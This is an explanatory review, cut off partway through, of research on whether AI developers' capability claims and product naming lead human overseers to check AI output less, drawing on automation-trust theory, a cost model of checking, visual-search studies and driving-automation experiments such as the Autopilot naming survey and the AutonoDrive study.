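# Do AI developers' capability claims weaken human oversight of their systems?

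## What capability claims are, and when it pays to check an AI's work

A capability claim is any statement by an AI developer about what its system can do or how often it is right. It can be a product name, a test score, a line in an advertisement or a paragraph of technical documentation. Human oversight here means a person inspecting the system's outputs or actions with the power to correct or stop them. That person has often seen the claim before using the system. For example, a lawyer who opens a new research tool has usually heard something about its accuracy, and that may affect how many of its citations the lawyer looks up.

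Institutions rely heavily on the lawyer's diligence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, note that well-publicised misconduct cases over AI tools in the legal sector prompted policies that make the user responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated answers. Research and healthcare have similar practices. If developers' claims lead these users to check less than they should, this safeguard is weaker than it appears. But checking less may be sensible if the claims are accurate, so not every drop in checking should be treated as a failure.

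### How claims reach users

Developers make capability claims most visibly in product names and marketing, and the names of driver-assistance systems are a familiar example. Benchmark announcements report how a system scored on a fixed set of test tasks. Documentation includes manuals, help pages and the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and risks. Executives also describe their systems in interviews and on social media. Deployers, which are organisations such as hospitals and law firms that use a developer's system, then repeat some of these claims in training sessions and internal announcements, and may leave out the qualifications. A nurse's belief about a system may therefore come from a developer's claim even if the nurse has never read anything the developer wrote.

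A developer's announcement and its research paper can describe the same system very differently. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark that compares AI models with industry experts on tasks from the experts' own fields. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's figures from 2025. The announcement described frontier models as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". The GDPval paper put GPT-5's speedup at 1.12 to 1.39 times when an expert reviews each output and redoes any that fail. Lijo calculates from GDPval's numbers that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if every draft were perfect. Someone who read only the announcement would have had little reason to think about review.

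### Trust, reliance and checking

Engineers and psychologists developed most of the vocabulary for this subject long before chatbots, in studies of cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead operators to monitor a machine poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance.

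*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers, undermining the benefits. With AI outputs, the corresponding errors are overreliance, which is accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance, which is rejecting correct ones.

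Lee and See also distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system produces. Beliefs about the system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but people act on that intention only if time and workload allow. A reviewer with forty documents due by five o'clock may distrust a tool and use its answers anyway. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance under such pressures.

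How much a person relies on an AI also doesn't determine how good their decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues describe an AI that makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven right and three wrong. A person who accepts all ten is right 70% of the time, and one who rejects all ten is right 30% of the time. Someone who accepts exactly seven could be right every time, if they reject the three wrong ones, or only 40% of the time, if they accept all three wrong ones and reject three right ones. Good decisions depend on telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and checking is the main way to do that. Checking an output means testing it against a source, one's own work or a trial run before acting on it.

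Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific, ranging from trust in particular functions and situations to trust in the system as a whole. Even an accurate overall score can leave users with poorly calibrated trust on specific tasks. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time across a test set, but 99% of the time on contract dates and 70% on foreign case law. A user who assumes 95% reliability on every task will check the dates too often and the case law too rarely.

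People can trust a system before they use it. Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, which *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* summarises, distinguishes a person's general tendency to trust, trust that depends on the situation, and learned trust. Learned trust has an initial part, held before the person interacts with the system, and a dynamic part, formed during the interaction. Capability claims affect the initial part. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* describes the same stage in automated driving, when people rely on information from others in place of their own driving experience. Lee and See explain that descriptions matter so much at this point because a new user has little record of the system's performance but may have a clear statement of its purpose. In a process-control study by Muir and Moray, operators who received a written description of what the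 automation was for began with a high level of trust in its purpose.

### From a claim to a missed error

For a capability claim to weaken oversight, four things have to happen in turn.

1. The claim changes what the user believes about the system's error rate.
2. The changed belief changes how much, or how carefully, the user checks.
3. The changed checking lets more errors through.
4. Experience with the system does not undo the effect.

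Capability claims do less to weaken oversight when sceptical users ignore them, or when firms require the same checks whatever their staff believe.

Hearsay about a system's reliability can change how people respond to it. Lee and See cite a 1995 experiment on alarms by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller. People tend to respond more slowly to warnings after they have met false alarms, but rumours that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this slowing, even though they conflicted with what the operators could see for themselves.

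The link between believing an AI is capable and checking its work less is less certain than it sounds. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose uninhabited vehicles for 120 simulated missions, using a decision aid that was correct on either 65% or 90% of them. People with the better aid trusted it more, decided faster and were more accurate overall. They were also more likely to accept its wrong advice, which Gegoff and colleagues suggest may reflect less monitoring and checking. These results are roughly what the standard account predicts.

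In a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, found no detectable association between general trust in a chatbot's answers and reporting that one double-checks them before acting. The correlation was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), on a scale where −1 would mean that the most trusting users always check least. The survey used a single question for each attitude, most respondents were students, and people may not check as often as they report. Even so, the result makes a strong inverse relationship between the two answers unlikely among users like these. A rise in trust alone is therefore poor evidence that checking has fallen.

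### When a check is worth its cost

Whether less checking does harm depends on what the check would have caught and what it would have cost. Let q be the error rate that the user believes in, d the chance that a check catches an error when there is one, L the loss from a missed error, and c the cost of a check. An unchecked output costs q × L on average. A checked output costs c, plus q × (1 − d) × L for the errors that slip past the check. Checking is the cheaper course when

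q × d × L > c

so the break-even error rate is c ÷ (d × L). If repairing a caught error also takes work, the cost of the repair comes off L in both formulas.

Suppose a missed error costs $200 and a $5 check catches 80% of errors. A check then saves an average of $160 when there is an error, so it breaks even at an error rate of 5 ÷ 160, or 3.125%. If the developer claims an error rate of 2% and the user believes it, the user expects a $5 check to save only $3.20 on average and stops checking. That decision loses money if the true error rate is above 3.125%.

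| True error rate | Cost per output without checking | Cost per output with checking | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4.00 | $5.80 | Do not check |
| 6% | $12.00 | $7.40 | Check |

Stopping checks saves $1.80 per output if the claim is true, but costs an extra $4.60 if the true error rate is 6%. The user behaves the same way in both cases, so an observer would need to know the true error rate and have some idea of the stakes to judge whether stopping was good oversight. Lee and See make a related point that operators' imperfect monitoring of automation may be optimal, because it balances the effort of monitoring against the probability of failure.

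Understated claims also do harm. If the true rate is 2% and the documentation is so cautious that users believe it is 6%, they will check everything and waste $1.80 each time. Some may give up on the tool. Lee and See describe how such a mistake can last because people who do not use a system learn little that could raise their trust in it.

A needless check wastes at most the $5 it costs, while skipping a check can lose up to $155, when the output was certain to be wrong. When a missed error costs many times more than a check, this difference is a reason to err on the side of checking. Some exaggerated capability claims also do no harm to checking. A user who believes the error rate is 4% when it is 6% still checks, because both rates are above the break-even rate.

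The rule gives the right answer for everyone only if the person who checks also bears the loss, but often a client or a patient bears it instead. If a reviewer bears only $50 of the $200, the reviewer's break-even rate rises to 12.5%, and the reviewer will skip checks at a true error rate of 6% even without an exaggerated claim. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this argument about software, where approving a change takes one click but working out what the code should do and running the tests takes real effort, so even a conscientious reviewer may skim when the consequences seem distant. It also cites experiments in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. Shallow review at a workplace is therefore weak evidence that a developer's claim caused it.

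In practice, checking ranges from a glance to a line-by-line reading. Lijo models it as a search that is more likely to find a defect the longer it lasts, though each extra minute adds less. In Lijo's example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through, so each one found saves 590 minutes. If a draft has a defect, the first minute of checking finds it about one time in five. Checking therefore saves time on average when more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective (5 ÷ 590).

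Above that rate, a worker who knows the tool's true error rate checks for longer when the tool is worse, and always stops when the risk of a remaining defect falls to the same level. About 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect whether the tool errs on 5% of them or 20%. In this model, an accurate claim that the tool has improved makes the work faster without changing its quality, until the tool is good enough to need no checking.

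If an exaggerated claim leads the worker to believe the tool errs on 1% of drafts when it errs on 10%, checking time falls from about 12 minutes to under one minute, and the share of drafts that go out with a defect rises tenfold, to 8.5%. The worker saves about 12 minutes per draft at first, but is 33.5 minutes worse off once the later effects of the extra defects are included. Believing the tool to be ten times worse than it is would leave the worker only about seven minutes worse off. The exact figures depend on simplifying assumptions, such as a steady search and no more than one important defect per draft. The direction of the effect is more robust, since Lijo shows that over-trust never lengthens the work or lets fewer defects through, whatever the pattern of the search. Lijo tested the prediction with AI reviewers, so the test is not direct evidence about people.

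### Why a false belief can last

A user who stops checking because of a false claim also stops collecting the evidence against it. In the $200 example, someone who checks every output at a true error rate of 6% will catch an error about once in every 21 outputs. Someone who checks nothing learns that the claim is false only if a loss comes to light and somebody traces it to the AI. Lee and See describe the same loop in older automation. People monitor a highly trusted system less often, so their trust may keep growing even when the system occasionally fails.

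*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that outside feedback helped people resist an AI assistant that argued for wrong answers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant and could change their answers. The researchers instructed helpful assistants to always argue for the right answer and unhelpful ones to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, which the researchers treat as equally persuasive. Reliance tended to start high and to fall only when participants saw evidence of inaccuracy.

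For this study, the researchers chose questions that people answer badly (an earlier group of students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing) and asked participants not to look anything up. By contrast, an accountant reading an AI's summary of familiar accounts gets some feedback from the text itself. The finding applies most directly when users cannot judge an answer by looking at it, which is also when people are most likely to want an AI's help.

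It is less clear how well people use the feedback they get. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that people learn how much to believe an AI's expressions of confidence, and that a highly confident error is the most informative event when the AI is overconfident. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), however, warns that corrective feedback may repeatedly fail to change people's reported beliefs about an AI, and proposes testing alternatives such as cumulative summaries of the AI's performance. People can also overcorrect. Lee and See cite work in which people who expected perfect automation stopped using it once they found that it made mistakes.

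Measuring an AI's error rate is expensive for users. In the $200 example, a user who wanted to be 95% confident that the error rate was below the break-even point would have to check 95 outputs in a row without finding an error, if checks caught every error. Because a check catches only 80% of errors, the user would have to check 119 outputs, at a cost of $595. A reliable claim spares each user that expense, which is the best argument for developers to publish error rates.

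Occasional checks are a cheaper compromise. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should confirm the steps of an AI agent, argues that as agents improve, checking matters less for catching frequent errors and more for keeping trust calibrated. In the example, checking one output in ten would add only 18 cents per output if the 2% claim were true. But if the true error rate were 6%, the user would get through about 208 outputs on average before catching the first error.

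### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The calculations so far treat d, the chance that a check catches an error, as fixed. In practice, d tends to fall as errors become rarer. Baddeley and Colquhoun's vigilance studies, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* discusses, suggested that people miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, but those signals appeared only briefly. Later experiments used images that stay on the screen until the searcher moves on, which is closer to reading a document. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues found searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners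 are also susceptible to it.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that searchers demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably decline. The shift was large, though publication bias may have inflated the estimate, since smaller studies reported the biggest shifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers the competing explanation that searchers' minds wander more often when there is seldom anything to find.

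Putting Wolfe's figures into the checking rule shows the size of the effect. With a $200 loss and a $5 check, a drop in detection from 93% to 70% raises the break-even error rate from about 2.7% to about 3.6%. Checking becomes less worthwhile just as errors become rarer, and the remaining errors are more likely to get through. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) draws the same conclusion for AI output, arguing that the cost of verifying highly accurate output can rise. It also points out that totals matter as well as rates. If AI triples the number of applications reaching a review agency and the agency becomes twice as accurate, it will still approve 50% more harmful applications than before.

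A capability claim might lower detection even among people who keep checking. In the visual-search experiments, searchers' expectations had their own effect. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which false feedback exaggerating how many targets people had missed made them more willing to report one. A claim that errors are rare could plausibly have the opposite effect. In the $200 example, with a true error rate of 6%, a fall in detection from 80% to 60% would raise the cost of each checked output from $7.40 to $9.80. The effect of capability claims on detection is still an inference, because the experiments changed expectations through feedback rather than advertising and had people search pictures rather than prose.

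Feedback is the obvious way to correct an inflated belief, but Caruso and colleagues found that giving it after every trial enlarges the low-prevalence effect, probably because it keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. So although prompt feedback teaches users to distrust a bad system, it may teach users of a good one to stop expecting errors.

Research on automation is consistent with this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as monitoring that falls below a normative rate and leads to failures, and reports that it is more likely with highly reliable systems. Lee and See cite experiments in which people with several tasks missed failures of reliable automation, while people whose only job was to watch it caught almost all of them. The multitasking result also held for experienced pilots and when faults were infrequent. In one flight simulation, people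 were substantially better at detecting later failures after doing the monitored task by hand for ten minutes.

How well people detect errors in current AI systems' work depends heavily on what they are shown. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people reviewing a verbose log of an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. Irons and colleagues had people judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles. Participants who saw relevant passages from the source judged about as accurately as those who had the full text, and worked faster. Participants who saw an AI-written explanation were also quick, but caught fewer wrong answers. On average, 30% of the answers in that experiment were wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The same people would probably catch a smaller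 share of errors in a tool that was wrong 2% of the time.

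## Driving automation: experiments and surveys on names and sales material

Carmakers were selling automation that needs constant supervision years before chatbots became common, and researchers have tested how its names and brochures affect the drivers who supervise it. On the scale used by SAE International, an engineering society, a Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to step in. A Level 3 system does all the driving in limited conditions and monitors the road itself, but the driver must take over when it signals.

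Driving offers the most direct measures of oversight in this field. Researchers can record whether drivers are looking at the road and time how long they take to grasp the wheel after the system hands back control. In contrast, researchers studying whether lawyers looked up a citation often have to rely on what the lawyers report.

### What drivers infer from a name

A system's name alone changes what people think they can safely do. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reported a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems then on sale: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random, giving about 800 sets of answers per name.

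The main figures come from a telephone survey about five system names, reported in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. Of the people who answered about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Autopilot also had the highest figure for every other behaviour in the survey, while the other four names differed less from one another. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other names. A few people in any telephone survey answer carelessly, so the difference between those two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

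Each driver heard randomly assigned names, so the gap between Autopilot and the rest reflects the names and people's existing associations with them. The interviewers did not mention manufacturers, but some drivers had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot in the news, so part of the effect may come from Tesla's reputation and past publicity. Either way, the drivers' beliefs came from something other than the car's performance.

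Drivers also underestimated one system, Cadillac's Super Cruise, which is designed for hands-free use and uses a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead. A third or fewer of those who heard its name thought it would be safe to let go of the wheel. *What's in a Name* (2017), a separate online survey, found that people associated names containing "Cruise" with lower levels of automation. Even the modest word "Assist" seemed to confuse them about whether the driver was assisting the system or the system was assisting the driver.

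A company's reputation may influence trust separately from its claims about a product. In *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, Kraus, Forster and colleagues introduced 519 people online to a Level 3 system, varied both its stated reliability and its brand's reputation, and measured trust three times. This design can help separate the two influences, but it cannot measure supervision because online participants have no road to monitor.

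None of these surveys can show how people drive, because people may not act on the opinions they give an interviewer. Someone who says texting is safe with Autopilot on may never do it. Alongside its survey, IIHS cites fatal Tesla crashes in which Autopilot was on and the car had detected no hands on the wheel. Those crashes show that some drivers misused Autopilot, but crash records don't show what the drivers thought the name meant. Judges and regulators later considered the name.

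### One car under two names

Singer and Jenness (2020) measured both beliefs and behaviour in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity. They taught 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system to use Super Cruise in a Cadillac with its badges covered. Half learned about the system as "AutonoDrive", from material that emphasised its capabilities and the work it would save them, and half as "DriveAssist", from material that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. In each group, some drivers read a booklet, some watched a video and some rode along for a demonstration.

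Both versions contained the same safety facts and no false statements, but they differed in presentation. The AutonoDrive booklet had a photograph of a smiling driver with both hands behind the head, whereas the DriveAssist driver's hands rested near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive video, the narrator sounded energetic for most of the script but read the limitations quickly and flatly. The AutonoDrive demonstrator lifted his hands dramatically from the wheel and vouched for the system's reliability.

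After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers understood that they could let go of the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to act at all times. But when the questionnaire described eight possible collisions, including one with a deer walking toward the lane, AutonoDrive drivers were significantly more confident in all eight that the system would act to avoid a crash. Singer and Jenness think the system was unlikely to do enough in most of them.

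AutonoDrive drivers were also more confident in seven of 18 scenarios about ordinary control of the car, including slowing down for a tollbooth, which the system could not do. If branding had no effect, about one of the 18 tests would be significant by chance. AutonoDrive drivers were also more willing to eat, talk on the phone or drive faster than usual with the system on.

Both groups knew that they had to keep checking, but the AutonoDrive drivers expected fewer of the failures that checking is meant to catch. People can therefore understand their duty to supervise and still underestimate the risk. A test of that understanding would have missed almost all of this difference.

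The drivers then drove the car about 31 miles on a quiet Maryland freeway, with a researcher in the passenger seat. Singer and Jenness coded the drivers' hand and foot positions from four two-minute stretches of video.

| Measure on the road | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel, first stretch | 81% | 61% | Significant (p = 0.028) |
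| Time with hands away from the wheel, all four stretches | 88% | 77% | Significant (p = 0.014) |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all four stretches | 70% | 54% | Significant (p = 0.013) |
| Time with the system switched on | 92–93% | 92–93% | Not significant |
| Average speed with the system on | Close to 60 mph | Close to 60 mph | Not significant |
| Took more than 4 seconds to retake the wheel | – | – | Not significant (p = 0.22) |
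| Took more than 5 seconds to retake the wheel | 23% | 6% | No separate test |

The presentation changed what drivers did with their hands and feet. Super Cruise allows drivers to let go of the wheel, and the training had explained this, so letting go was not a lapse. It shows confidence and leaves the driver slightly further from the controls. None of these measures recorded where drivers looked, although a Level 2 driver's main job is to watch the road. The branding could have had only a limited effect on where they looked, because Super Cruise issues escalating alerts when a driver looks away for several seconds.

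The hand-off came closer to testing how well drivers supervised the system. Near the eastern end of the route, the system reached the edge of its usable area and returned control without advance notice, flashing a red light bar on the steering wheel and sounding an alert. Singer and Jenness analysed the responses of 76 drivers, excluding those who already had a hand on the wheel or were not using the system. They counted responses over 4 seconds as too slow, and the two groups did not differ significantly on that measure.

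*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet on the study, gives a different impression. Its key findings include that AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to take five seconds or longer, but it omits the non-significant result at four seconds. The percentages behind the claim, 23% and 6%, represent about nine and two drivers.

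The study was too small to reliably detect a true difference of 23% against 6%. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 66 drivers in each group, and the study had an average of 38. The researcher also told drivers who were slow to take the wheel to do so, which cut short the longest delays, and some drivers may have waited for that instruction. The result is therefore weak evidence that branding makes drivers slower to take the wheel, but it is not good evidence that branding has no effect.

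The type of training had a clearer effect than the name. Under either name, people who had a ride-along demonstration were the least likely to respond within four seconds (p = 0.043). They kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had watched the video. Singer and Jenness suggest that seeing the system work had made them more confident. A successful demonstration is also a capability claim, and drivers may have found it more convincing than a booklet.

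The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name, because the photographs, tone of voice and emphasis also changed. When Singer and Jenness asked about the name afterwards, 42% of AutonoDrive drivers felt it made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of DriveAssist drivers. The researchers suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognise it as misleading. That is possible, but the comparison is between groups, so the drivers who recognised the name as misleading may not have been the ones who overestimated the system.

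Real buyers are likely to know less than either group of drivers did. Singer and Jenness cite interviews in which Boston-area car salespeople described safety systems with widely varying accuracy, and many of the descriptions were inadequate or wrong. The researchers also had the impression that many participants arrived expecting the car to do more of the driving than it could, and that the training corrected them.

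### Where drivers look and how fast they take over

A 2018 German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler tested attention directly. Forty people received an introduction meant either to raise or to lower their trust, then took a 17-minute motorway drive in a simulated Level 3 car, with another task to do along the way. They met three traffic situations. The first and third were harmless and taking over was optional, but in the second the driver had to take over to avoid a collision.

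Drivers given the trust-raising introduction spent less time looking at the road and instruments and more time on the other task. In the critical situation, they took control 1,154 milliseconds later on average. A car at 60 mph covers about 31 metres in that time. Their smallest margin before impact was also 933 milliseconds shorter on average. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. If the groups were equal in size and the introductions made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about 2% of the time.

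These are the most serious consequences in any of the driving experiments here, but the groups' introductions differed in more than wording. FAAC's *Driver Research*, an article from a company that makes driving simulators, describes them. Both groups watched a video about automated driving, but the trust-lowering version had an extra scene in which the occupant took over. The written overview told the trust-lowering group that a take-over could happen at any time and the other group that it was possible but unlikely. Everyone then took a practice drive of about two minutes, in which the trust-lowering group had to take control at short notice to avoid a disabled vehicle, while the other group practised on an empty road.

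One group had therefore rehearsed an emergency much like the one that later caused the crashes. Practising an emergency can teach a skill as well as change a belief, though FAAC describes the changes as tiny adjustments to training. The practice may also have made people more watchful regardless of the text. The experiment shows that an introduction as a whole can affect attention and crashes, but not how much of the effect an advertisement or a manual would have had by itself.

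The gaze result also needs careful interpretation because the system was Level 3. Drivers at that level may do something else while the car drives, provided they can take over on request, so looking away was partly a sensible use of the product. The late take-overs are stronger evidence of poor oversight because Level 3 drivers must still respond to requests.

Accounts of the two harmless situations conflict. Singer and Jenness describe the trust-raising group as less likely to intervene when the automation's safety was questionable, and FAAC also reports that the trust-lowering group took control more often. The study's abstract reports the opposite: the odds of overruling the system were 3.65 to 5 times higher in the trust-raising group. An error in the abstract is the more likely explanation, because the first version fits better with the gaze and crash results. Until someone resolves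 the conflict, the harmless situations are poor evidence in either direction.

The closest later test found a smaller effect. In *The Impact of a Priori Information on Drivers' Mental Models* (2024), 45 people used a simulated car that combined Level 2 and Level 3 functions. One group learned every activation requirement and system limit that would come up in a thirty-minute drive, while the other learned only one in three of each. Complete information helped people rely on the system better, but it did not change how quickly or how well they took over.

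That manipulation left out the system's limits, which a company can easily do without writing a false sentence. The study found no effect on take-overs, so we can be less confident that wording caused the six crashes in the German study. But a study of 45 people could have missed a modest delay, and leaving out limits may affect drivers less than telling them that they will probably never have to act.

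A more recent simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), supports the link between trust and attention but does not test the effect of capability claims. Drivers with higher trust looked at a tablet sooner and, during automated driving, took longer to first look at the central mirror. These are correlations, so a third factor, such as a relaxed temperament, could explain both the trust and the inattention. The results contrast with Pyae's survey of chatbot users, in which trust and self-reported double-checking were almost unrelated. One possible reason is that eye trackers pick up small lapses that people do not notice or report.

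Drivers can also react late for reasons unrelated to marketing. A driver who misreads the dashboard, for example, may take over late even if they know how often the system fails. IIHS describes a second study, in which 80 volunteers watched videos of a Mercedes dashboard and had to say whether its driver-assistance functions were active. Most untrained volunteers struggled to tell when lane centring had switched off. Trained volunteers did better, but often could not explain why it had switched off.

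### Whether driving corrects the belief

Inflated beliefs would matter less if a few hours of driving corrected them, and in one experiment, experience did much to correct them. Singer and Jenness describe a 2013 study by Beggiato and Krems on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Fifty-one people each read one of three descriptions of the system: an accurate one, one that left out potential problems, or one that added problems that did not exist. They then drove in a simulator three times over six weeks.

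The groups began with very different ideas of what the system could do, but their answers became more accurate as they drove. Trust started higher among people who had read the accurate or overstated description than among those who had read the understated one. Over the following drives, it generally rose in the accurate and understated groups but fell in the overstated group, which finished with the lowest trust of the three. A company that hides a product's limits may therefore gain no more initial trust than it would by describing the product accurately, and may lose some later. The early drives are the dangerous period for oversight because people are using the system before they have learned what the description left out.

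In the Maryland experiment, both groups became more confident in the car after driving it, even about things it could not do. Before the drive, 27% of DriveAssist drivers wrongly expected the system to slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high, and 62% did afterwards.

The gap between the two groups narrowed because the more cautious DriveAssist drivers moved toward the overconfident AutonoDrive drivers. The number of collision scenarios in which the groups differed significantly fell from eight to three. DriveAssist drivers had become more confident in five of the eight, while the AutonoDrive drivers' answers had not changed significantly. A researcher who looked only at the difference between the groups could mistake this for learning.

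Other differences lasted. After the drive, 84% of DriveAssist drivers still knew that the system did not respond to vehicles at its sides, but only 44% of AutonoDrive drivers did. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024), the later journal version of the study, concludes that most but not all of the differences persisted.

Singer and Jenness offer a plausible explanation for the contrast with Beggiato and Krems's 2013 study. Their drivers spent about half an hour on an easy road in dry daylight and rarely met anything that could prove a belief wrong. A pleasant drive may have raised their opinion of the whole system, including parts they had not used. Participants in the 2013 study gave more accurate answers as they gained experience of the system's behaviour.

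A 2015 study by Beggiato, Krems and two colleagues, which Singer and Jenness also describe, supports this account. Fifteen people new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. Their learning, trust and acceptance changed most in the first few drives and stabilized after the fifth, or about three and a half hours of driving. They tended to forget limits they had learned about in training if they never encountered them on the road.

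People are most likely to forget rare limits in this way. Suppose a limit comes up on one drive in 100. A driver has less than a 5% chance of meeting it in the first five drives and less than a 10% chance in the first ten. By then, the driver may have settled on a view of the system and forgotten the manual's warning.

People's behaviour may not change even when their opinion does. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, had 42 people watch 30 videos of take-over situations, after inducing overtrust in one group and undertrust in the other. The system in the videos was 95%, 80% or 70% accurate. In both groups, stated trust quickly adjusted to the accuracy people saw, but a behavioural measure of trust continued to reflect their starting point. Watching videos is very different from driving, but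 the result suggests that a user who says they have learned to distrust a product may still act on their first impression.

Experience with a system can build trust without marketing. In *Do you trust me?*, people spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself, although an experimenter in the back seat was steering it. When the car swerved around a sudden hazard, most of them did not intervene. *Do you trust me?* infers that they trusted the system. But not intervening can be the right choice when a car is already avoiding a hazard, so their inaction is not evidence that they had stopped supervising properly.

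### How far driving carries over to text and code

The findings about belief probably transfer best to AI models, since nothing about the AutonoDrive result seems peculiar to cars. If a developer announces a test score in large type and describes the failures on a later page, readers may overestimate the product even though every sentence is true. The Maryland drivers had also just completed a short training session on the material, whereas someone who skims an announcement about an AI model is likely to absorb less of the fine print.

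How closely overseeing an AI resembles overseeing an automated car depends on how the AI is used. A programmer who watches a coding agent and can interrupt it at any moment is in much the same position as a Level 2 driver. If the agent works alone and asks for approval before certain steps, the programmer's position is closer to that of a Level 3 driver. A lawyer reading a finished memo has no close counterpart in these studies. A delay of 1.2 seconds before the lawyer opens a source is harmless. The risk is that the lawyer never opens it, which no driving experiment measured.

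A false capability claim probably weakens oversight of text more than oversight of driving, because looking up a citation can take several minutes and the client may bear the loss, whereas a driver checks the road by looking up and will be in any crash. However, a firm can require a second reader for every document, while a driver alone on a freeway has no one else to check the road.

Drivers also start with more relevant skill than people who consult an AI on an unfamiliar subject. Everyone in the Maryland study had held a licence for at least three years and knew what competent driving looked like. The AI users may read a wrong answer carefully and still accept it, so measuring their attention would overstate the quality of their oversight.

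The largest difference between driving automation and AI text is the feedback users get. When a Level 2 car hands back control, a light flashes and an alarm sounds, and the driver can see through the windscreen if the car drifts. An invented court case in AI text looks like a real one. The correction that Beggiato and Krems found depended on people discovering how the system behaved. Users who leave AI text unchecked get little such evidence, so they are closer to the people in Maryland who, after a half-hour drive, were more confident about situations they had never met.

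## Experiments that state an AI's accuracy as a number

Experiments on stated accuracy can change only a single number, whereas the driving studies changed several things at once, such as the name, the photographs and the practice drive. In the usual design, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then decides whether to keep their own or switch. If two groups see the same AI answers but different accuracy figures, a reliable difference in switching must come from the figures.

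Researchers usually report a switch rate. If someone disagrees with the AI on ten questions and changes four answers to match it, their switch rate is 40%. Many also report agreement, the share of all final answers that match the AI's. People can reach the same answer as the AI on their own, so the switch rate is the better measure of its influence.

### Stated accuracy before and after feedback

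*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three such experiments with nearly 3,800 Americans recruited on an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read profiles from real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw an AI model's prediction and could change their own.

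The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some saw no accuracy figure, and the rest were told that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those scores on 500 test cases. All four models made identical predictions on the forty dates in the experiment. After twenty dates, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. For the group told 95%, this resembled using a product that performs worse in practice than on its developer's tests.

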